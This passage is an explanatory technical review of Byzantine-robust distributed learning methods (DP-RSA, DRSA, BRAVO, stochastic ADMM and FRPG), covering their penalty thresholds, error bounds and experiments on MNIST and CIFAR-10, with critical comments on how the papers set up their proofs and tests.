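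The formula has no term that multiplies p by q. Zhu and Ling present this as the main advantage over gradient aggregation, where earlier research found that the two effects multiply. The error of a robust gradient rule is proportional to the spread of the regular messages, which privacy noise increases. In RSA, the cap on a worker's influence does not depend on how noisy the other workers are. Zhu and Ling therefore describe the privacy mechanisms as "good-will attacks", whose damage adds to the rest.

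The effects of noise and attacks add up only as long as λ stays fixed. If the operator raises λ to preserve consensus, they multiply here as well. Noisy signs average 1 − 2p times the true ones, so the regular workers behave as if the penalty weight were (1 − 2p)λ, and this reduced weight must be at least λ0 for them to reach consensus. At ε = 0.2, λ must then be about ten times as large as without privacy, which makes the attackers' part of the floor, λ²q²d, about 100 times as large. At ε = 1.38, the attackers' part becomes 2.8 times as large.

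However, the noise part of the floor comes partly from how the proof is set up. Zhu and Ling measure progress on a penalised problem with weight (1 − p)λ, which makes the flips appear as a systematic error. If the weight is (1 − 2p)λ instead, the errors from flipping average zero, and smaller steps reduce their effect just as they reduce batch noise. This argument requires each worker to use the same noisy signs in its own update, as the proof assumes.

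### Tests of the private version

On MNIST, 30 workers, three of them Byzantine, trained a neural network with two layers of 50 neurons. On CIFAR-10, 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, trained the classifier with 368,000 parameters. For the heterogeneous tests, Zhu and Ling spread half of each class evenly over all workers and gave the other half to three workers on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. This split is milder than the one from 2019 because every worker has some examples of every class.

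DP-RSA came close to ordinary RSA on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, whether the attackers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10,000 or copied a regular worker on heterogeneous data. Under the copying attack, the geometric median and signSGD almost failed on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. On evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, the geometric median withstood the random vectors, but signSGD did not.

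In Zhu and Ling's additional tests, flipping signs at low privacy losses clearly slowed convergence on evenly distributed data, while the Gaussian mechanism performed about equally well at all three levels. They explain that the models approach each other during training, so the Gaussian mechanism needs less noise. But with a constant step size, the minimum required σ, 4Δ/ε, does not shrink. If M were 1, σ would have to stay above 0.2 at ε = 0.4 and α = 0.01. Zhu and Ling report ε but neither σ nor M, so the actual noise in these tests is unknown.

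Further tests with the Gaussian mechanism used the copying attack. Increasing the number of attackers from three to nine made little difference on MNIST, but increasing it from two to six on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy considerably. The choice of λ mattered less for the larger network, used on CIFAR-10, where even 0.0001 and 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, results were good between 0.005 and 0.02 and much worse at 0.001 and 0.05.

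Zhu and Ling also tested attackers that multiply their true model by −5. None of the three attacks pushes the master persistently in a direction chosen to do damage. The experiments therefore don't test the weakness shown in the table of flip probabilities, that a few attackers can outvote many noisy regular workers.

### Networks without a master

The methods so far need a master that every worker can reach and trust. Peng, Li and Ling (2020) removed the master in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks*. In their method, later named DRSA, agents exchange models with their neighbours in a network, as in the work of Ben-Ameur and colleagues, but train on random batches of data.

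Each regular agent i has its own loss fi and its own copy of the regulariser f0. The penalty is λ times the l1 distance between the two models at the ends of each link. This gives the update

new xi = xi − α ( gi + ∇f0(xi) + λ × the sum of sign(xi − xj) over all neighbours j ).

A Byzantine neighbour can send any vector as xj, and it can send different vectors to different agents. Each neighbour can move a coordinate of xi by at most αλ per round. Agents send whole models because each agent needs its neighbour's model to compute sign(xi − xj). The method therefore does not use the one-bit messages of the version with a master.

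Peng and colleagues assume that the regular agents stay connected to one another when all Byzantine agents and their links are removed. A regular agent whose neighbours are all Byzantine could learn only from its own data. They set no direct limit on the number of Byzantine agents.

The strength of penalty needed for consensus now depends on the network. Let g be the largest absolute coordinate of any regular agent's gradient at the target x*, including the gradient of f0. Peng and colleagues prove that consensus on x* solves the penalised problem if λ is at least

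λ0 = g√r / s.

Here s is the smallest non-zero singular value of the network's incidence matrix. This matrix has one row for each regular agent and one column for each link between regular agents. Each column has 1 and −1 in the rows of the two agents it links, and 0 elsewhere. The value of s is small when few links hold the network together.

This condition is sufficient but often much stricter than necessary. The table compares it with the exact condition of Ben-Ameur and colleagues, which depends on how many links leave each group of agents. All values are calculated for 27 regular agents, and the last column assumes the least favourable slopes of size up to g.

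| Network | Threshold λ0 of Peng and colleagues | Threshold from the exact condition, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | g | 0.07g |
| Ring | 22g | 6.5g |
| Line | 45g | 13g |

When the agents are connected in a line, the disagreement between one half and the other has to pass through a single link, so that link needs a strong penalty. In the fully linked network, the disagreement spreads over 182 links. An operator who followed the sufficient condition in that network would choose a λ at least 14 times as large as necessary, which would make an error floor that grows with λ² about 200 times as high.

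The convergence theorem resembles the one for RSA. If qi is the number of Byzantine neighbours of agent i, the squared error, summed over all regular agents, shrinks like 1/k down to a floor of order

λ²d × the sum of qi² over the regular agents.

Because of the square, the sum depends on how the attackers' links are spread across agents. Three links add 9 if they all lead to one agent, but only 3 if they lead to three different agents.

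Peng and colleagues also allow links that come and go, as between moving robots. They weight each link by the share of rounds in which it is active, and only the resulting average network has to be connected. Rarely active links make the weighted singular value smaller and the threshold higher. The error floor also gains a term that grows with the squared numbers of regular neighbours, so the theorem allows some error even without attackers.

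### Thirty agents on MNIST

In the tests, 30 agents trained softmax regression on MNIST, and each pair of agents was linked with probability 0.7. Peng and colleagues measured the accuracy of one randomly chosen regular agent. They compared DRSA with DPSGD, in which agents average their neighbours' models, and with BRIDGE-S and ByRDiE-S, two methods based on the coordinate-wise trimmed mean.

With three Byzantine agents and evenly distributed data, DPSGD failed under every attack. DRSA was the most accurate method when the attackers sent vectors of 100s, and its lead grew when they multiplied their models by −4. All three robust methods withstood a third attack, in which the Byzantine agents chose their messages so that all the models an agent received added up to zero.

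In the heterogeneous test, each group of three agents held the images of one digit. The six Byzantine agents held the eights and nines and copied one regular agent, so accuracy could not exceed about 0.8. DRSA and DPSGD both did well, with almost identical performance. The trimmed-mean methods did poorly because nine agents (the six attackers, the agent they copied and the two others with its digit) in effect represented the same digit.

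This result adds the comparison with plain averaging that the 2019 experiments lacked. It confirms that the penalty preserves the contributions of agents with unusual data, which trimming can remove. Plain averaging also preserves them, so the copying test is not evidence that DRSA is more robust than averaging. That evidence comes from the tests of other attacks, which used evenly distributed data. None of these tests combined extremely heterogeneous data with an attack that makes averaging fail.

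As in 2019, the settings varied with the attack. Peng and colleagues used penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.02 and initial step sizes from 0.28 to 0.9. They also tuned the competing methods' step sizes by hand.

In the changing networks, each link was active in 1 or 0.5 per cent of the rounds, so an agent received messages from at least one neighbour in roughly one round out of five or ten. Peng and colleagues raised λ from 0.01 to 0.2 and 0.4 respectively, which gives an average weight of 0.002 in both cases once λ is multiplied by the links' activity. The attackers sent vectors with every entry equal to 100. Accuracy stayed almost the same as in the fixed network, though the agents' models differed more from one another.

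### Removing the batch noise

As in RSA, a constant step size leaves DRSA fluctuating around its solution, partly because of batch noise, while shrinking steps slow training. Peng, Li and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, avoid this trade-off with two methods that correct the gradients, BRAVO-SAGA and BRAVO-LSVRG.

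In BRAVO-SAGA, each agent keeps a table with the latest gradient it has computed for each of its J data records. When it draws a record, it uses

gi = (new gradient of this record) − (stored gradient of this record) + (average of all stored gradients)

and then updates the table. On average over the draws, the last two terms cancel, so gi still has the correct mean. Suppose an agent has three records with slopes 2, 5 and 8, and the stored slopes are 1.9, 5.2 and 7.7. Plain SGD would use 2, 5 or 8. The corrected slope is 5.03, 4.73 or 5.23, always close to the true mean of 5. The correction improves as the model settles, because the stored gradients then differ less and less from the current ones.

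The table can take a lot of memory. For 600 MNIST images and the 7,840 weights of softmax regression, it holds 4.7 million numbers, or about 19 MB. For 2,500 images and the 368,000-parameter classifier, it would take about 3.7 GB. BRAVO-LSVRG replaces the table with a single reference model, and the agent computes the gradient over all its data at that model. In each round, the agent takes the drawn record's gradient at its current model, subtracts the same record's gradient at the reference model, and adds the full gradient at the reference model. With probability 1/J, it makes its current model the new reference. According to Peng and colleagues, this method roughly doubles the computation per round.

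Both methods converge linearly, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor. The floor no longer includes batch noise and has two parts. The first is proportional to the step size α, comes from the fixed size of the signs, and exists even without attackers. The second is of order λ²d times the sum of the qi².

The theorem guarantees only slow convergence. It requires α to be at most η/(12L²J), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradients and η is at most about half of the smallest value of 2μiLi/(μi + Li). For J = 600, L = 1 and η = 0.01, α could be at most about 0.0000014, and reducing the error by a factor of about 2.7 would take about 72 million rounds. The experiments used α = 0.01, and the loss that Peng and colleagues state for them has no regulariser, so it lacks the strong convexity that the theorem requires.

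### In what sense the remaining error is optimal

Peng and colleagues also prove that no method of a certain class can do better in general than an error of order λ²d times the sum of the qi². The class consists of methods for the penalised problem in which

- all regular agents start from the same model and draw their records independently and uniformly;
- each agent's model always equals its starting model plus a linear combination of the directions used so far;
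- each direction is the sum of an estimate of the agent's gradient, which is correct on average and combines gradients computed so far, and λ times the signs of the differences from its neighbours.

For any such method, there are strongly convex losses with Lipschitz gradients, a network whose regular agents are connected, and an attack that together cause an error of this order.

The proof constructs a case in which the regular agents never move. Each has q Byzantine neighbours and, in each coordinate, the loss ½x² − λqx, which is smallest at x = λq. The regular agents all start at 0, where the slope is −λq. Their Byzantine neighbours always send negative numbers, so the q sign terms add +λq and cancel the slope. The sign terms between regular agents are zero because these agents hold the same value and sign(0) = 0. Every update is therefore zero, and each regular agent stays λq away from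 the solution in every coordinate, however long training runs.

For λ = 0.02 and three Byzantine neighbours, the agents should reach 0.06 but stay at 0. The same construction works for a loss of (μ/2)x² − λqx, whose minimum is at λq/μ. For losses with this constant curvature, the part of the upper bound due to attackers is at best eight times the squared error in the example. The bound for DRSA and BRAVO is thus much tighter than the bound for RSA with a master, where only f0 counteracts the attack.

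BRAVO is "optimal" only in a narrow sense. Its upper bound matches the lower bound in order only if the step size is small enough, or if the sums of the squared numbers of regular and Byzantine neighbours are similar. More importantly, the theorem applies only to the penalised problem with a given λ. A method without this penalty could have a smaller error on the original problem, and Peng and colleagues leave the lower bound for that problem open. The theorem also does not cover solvers that replace the signs with something else.

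The experiments used 100 agents, 20 of them Byzantine, and softmax regression on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On evenly distributed data, the BRAVO methods learned faster and more accurately than DRSA, particularly on Fashion-MNIST, where the gradients are noisier. In the copying test on heterogeneous data, BRAVO and DRSA both came close to the best possible accuracy of 0.8, while the two trimmed-mean methods failed. Correcting the gradients therefore mainly improves speed and precision, and does not change what an attacker can do with its capped influence. λ again ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02, depending on the attack.

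### Replacing signs with a gradual pull

The signs also cause fluctuation. Suppose a regular worker's loss has a slope of −0.4 at consensus and λ is 0.5. To balance this slope on average, the worker has to send one sign in 90 per cent of the rounds and the opposite sign in the other 10 per cent, which moves the models back and forth. A constant 0.4 would balance the slope without this movement.

*Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* uses such a number. The method in the title (ADMM) is a standard way to minimise the sum of two functions that are easy to handle separately, here the losses and the penalty. It gives the penalty its own copies of the models at both ends of each link. It then alternates between updating the models, updating the copies, and adjusting the Lagrange multipliers that pull the models and copies together. The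 paper shows that the copies can be eliminated from the calculation, leaving one vector yi for each worker, with entries between −λ and λ.

Worker i: new xi = xi − α ( gi + 2yi − previous yi )

Master: new x0 = x0 − α0 ( ∇f0(x0) − the sum of (2yi − previous yi) over all workers )

After both updates, worker i adds (β/2)(xi − x0) to yi, where β is a positive constant, and clips each entry to the range from −λ to λ. It then sends the new yi to the master. As long as the models disagree, yi keeps changing. At consensus, it stays at the value that balances the worker's slope, as in the proof of Theorem 1.

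Each round takes as much computation and communication as RSA does when workers send whole models, but each worker also has to store yi. The reduction in communication from one-bit messages is lost, because yi consists of ordinary numbers. Under the assumptions of Theorem 2, the error falls at a rate of 1/k to a neighbourhood of the solution.

The limit on a Byzantine worker's influence becomes slightly looser. The worker can report any value between −λ and λ, and the master can detect anything outside this range. But the master uses 2yi − previous yi, so a worker that switches from −λ to λ contributes 3λ in that round, three times as much as in RSA. With a constant step size, its contributions over K rounds still add up to at most (K + 2)λ, because the extra contributions in opposite directions cancel.

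The most direct attack also still works against a better solver. A worker that always reports λ pushes as hard as one that always sends the same sign in RSA. For the quadratic losses considered earlier, attackers can still shift the solution by λq/r. The lower bound of Peng and colleagues does not apply to ADMM, because ADMM does not move along the signs of model differences, but this shift shows that ADMM still leaves an error.

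### Momentum and fewer exchanges

In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning Over Heterogeneous Datasets*, Dong, Giannakis and colleagues (2020) change both the penalty and the model updates. Their penalty must be convex and differentiable, with a bounded gradient norm, and they suggest a Huber-type penalty. This still limits each worker's influence, but that influence now shrinks as the models approach each other.

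Like a squared penalty, and for the same reason, a smooth penalty does not produce exact consensus. If the pull grows linearly from zero to its maximum of 0.5 over a distance of 0.01, a worker whose loss has a slope of 0.2 settles 0.004 away from the master. Dong and colleagues consider some difference desirable on heterogeneous data, and the operator can reduce the gap by narrowing the quadratic part of the penalty.

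Their algorithm, FRPG (fault-resilient proximal gradient), uses Nesterov's acceleration. Besides its current model, each machine keeps a second sequence that accumulates past steps, and computes the next gradient at a point between the two. This is a form of momentum, which speeds up progress when successive gradients point in similar directions. Dong and colleagues warn that adding it to plain SGD makes training diverge when some workers are faulty. In FRPG, the faulty workers' messages affect the server's accumulated sequence only through the capped penalty gradients.

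The workers also take a proximal step. An ordinary subgradient step uses the direction of the pull at the worker's old position and may overshoot. A proximal step finds the new position at which the penalty and the gradient step balance. In the earlier example of oscillation, the workers hold 2.00, the master holds 2.01 and αλ is 0.05. With the plain l1 penalty, a subgradient step moves the workers to 2.05, beyond the master, while a proximal step moves them only to 2.01. FRPG also uses the server's newest model for this step, because an outdated one would slow convergence.

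Dong and colleagues prove that FRPG converges faster than RSA for strongly convex losses, and it also converged faster in their tests on several datasets. They give RSA's rate as log k/√k, which applies to the step sizes Li and colleagues used in practice. Theorem 2 guarantees RSA a rate of 1/k with faster-shrinking steps, so part of FRPG's theoretical advantage depends on which step sizes RSA uses.

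In LFRPG, a local variant of FRPG, the master and the workers exchange messages only periodically, and the workers train on their own in between. LFRPG converges faster than FRPG for the same number of exchanges. The master also broadcasts its full model less often, a saving that sign messages do not provide.
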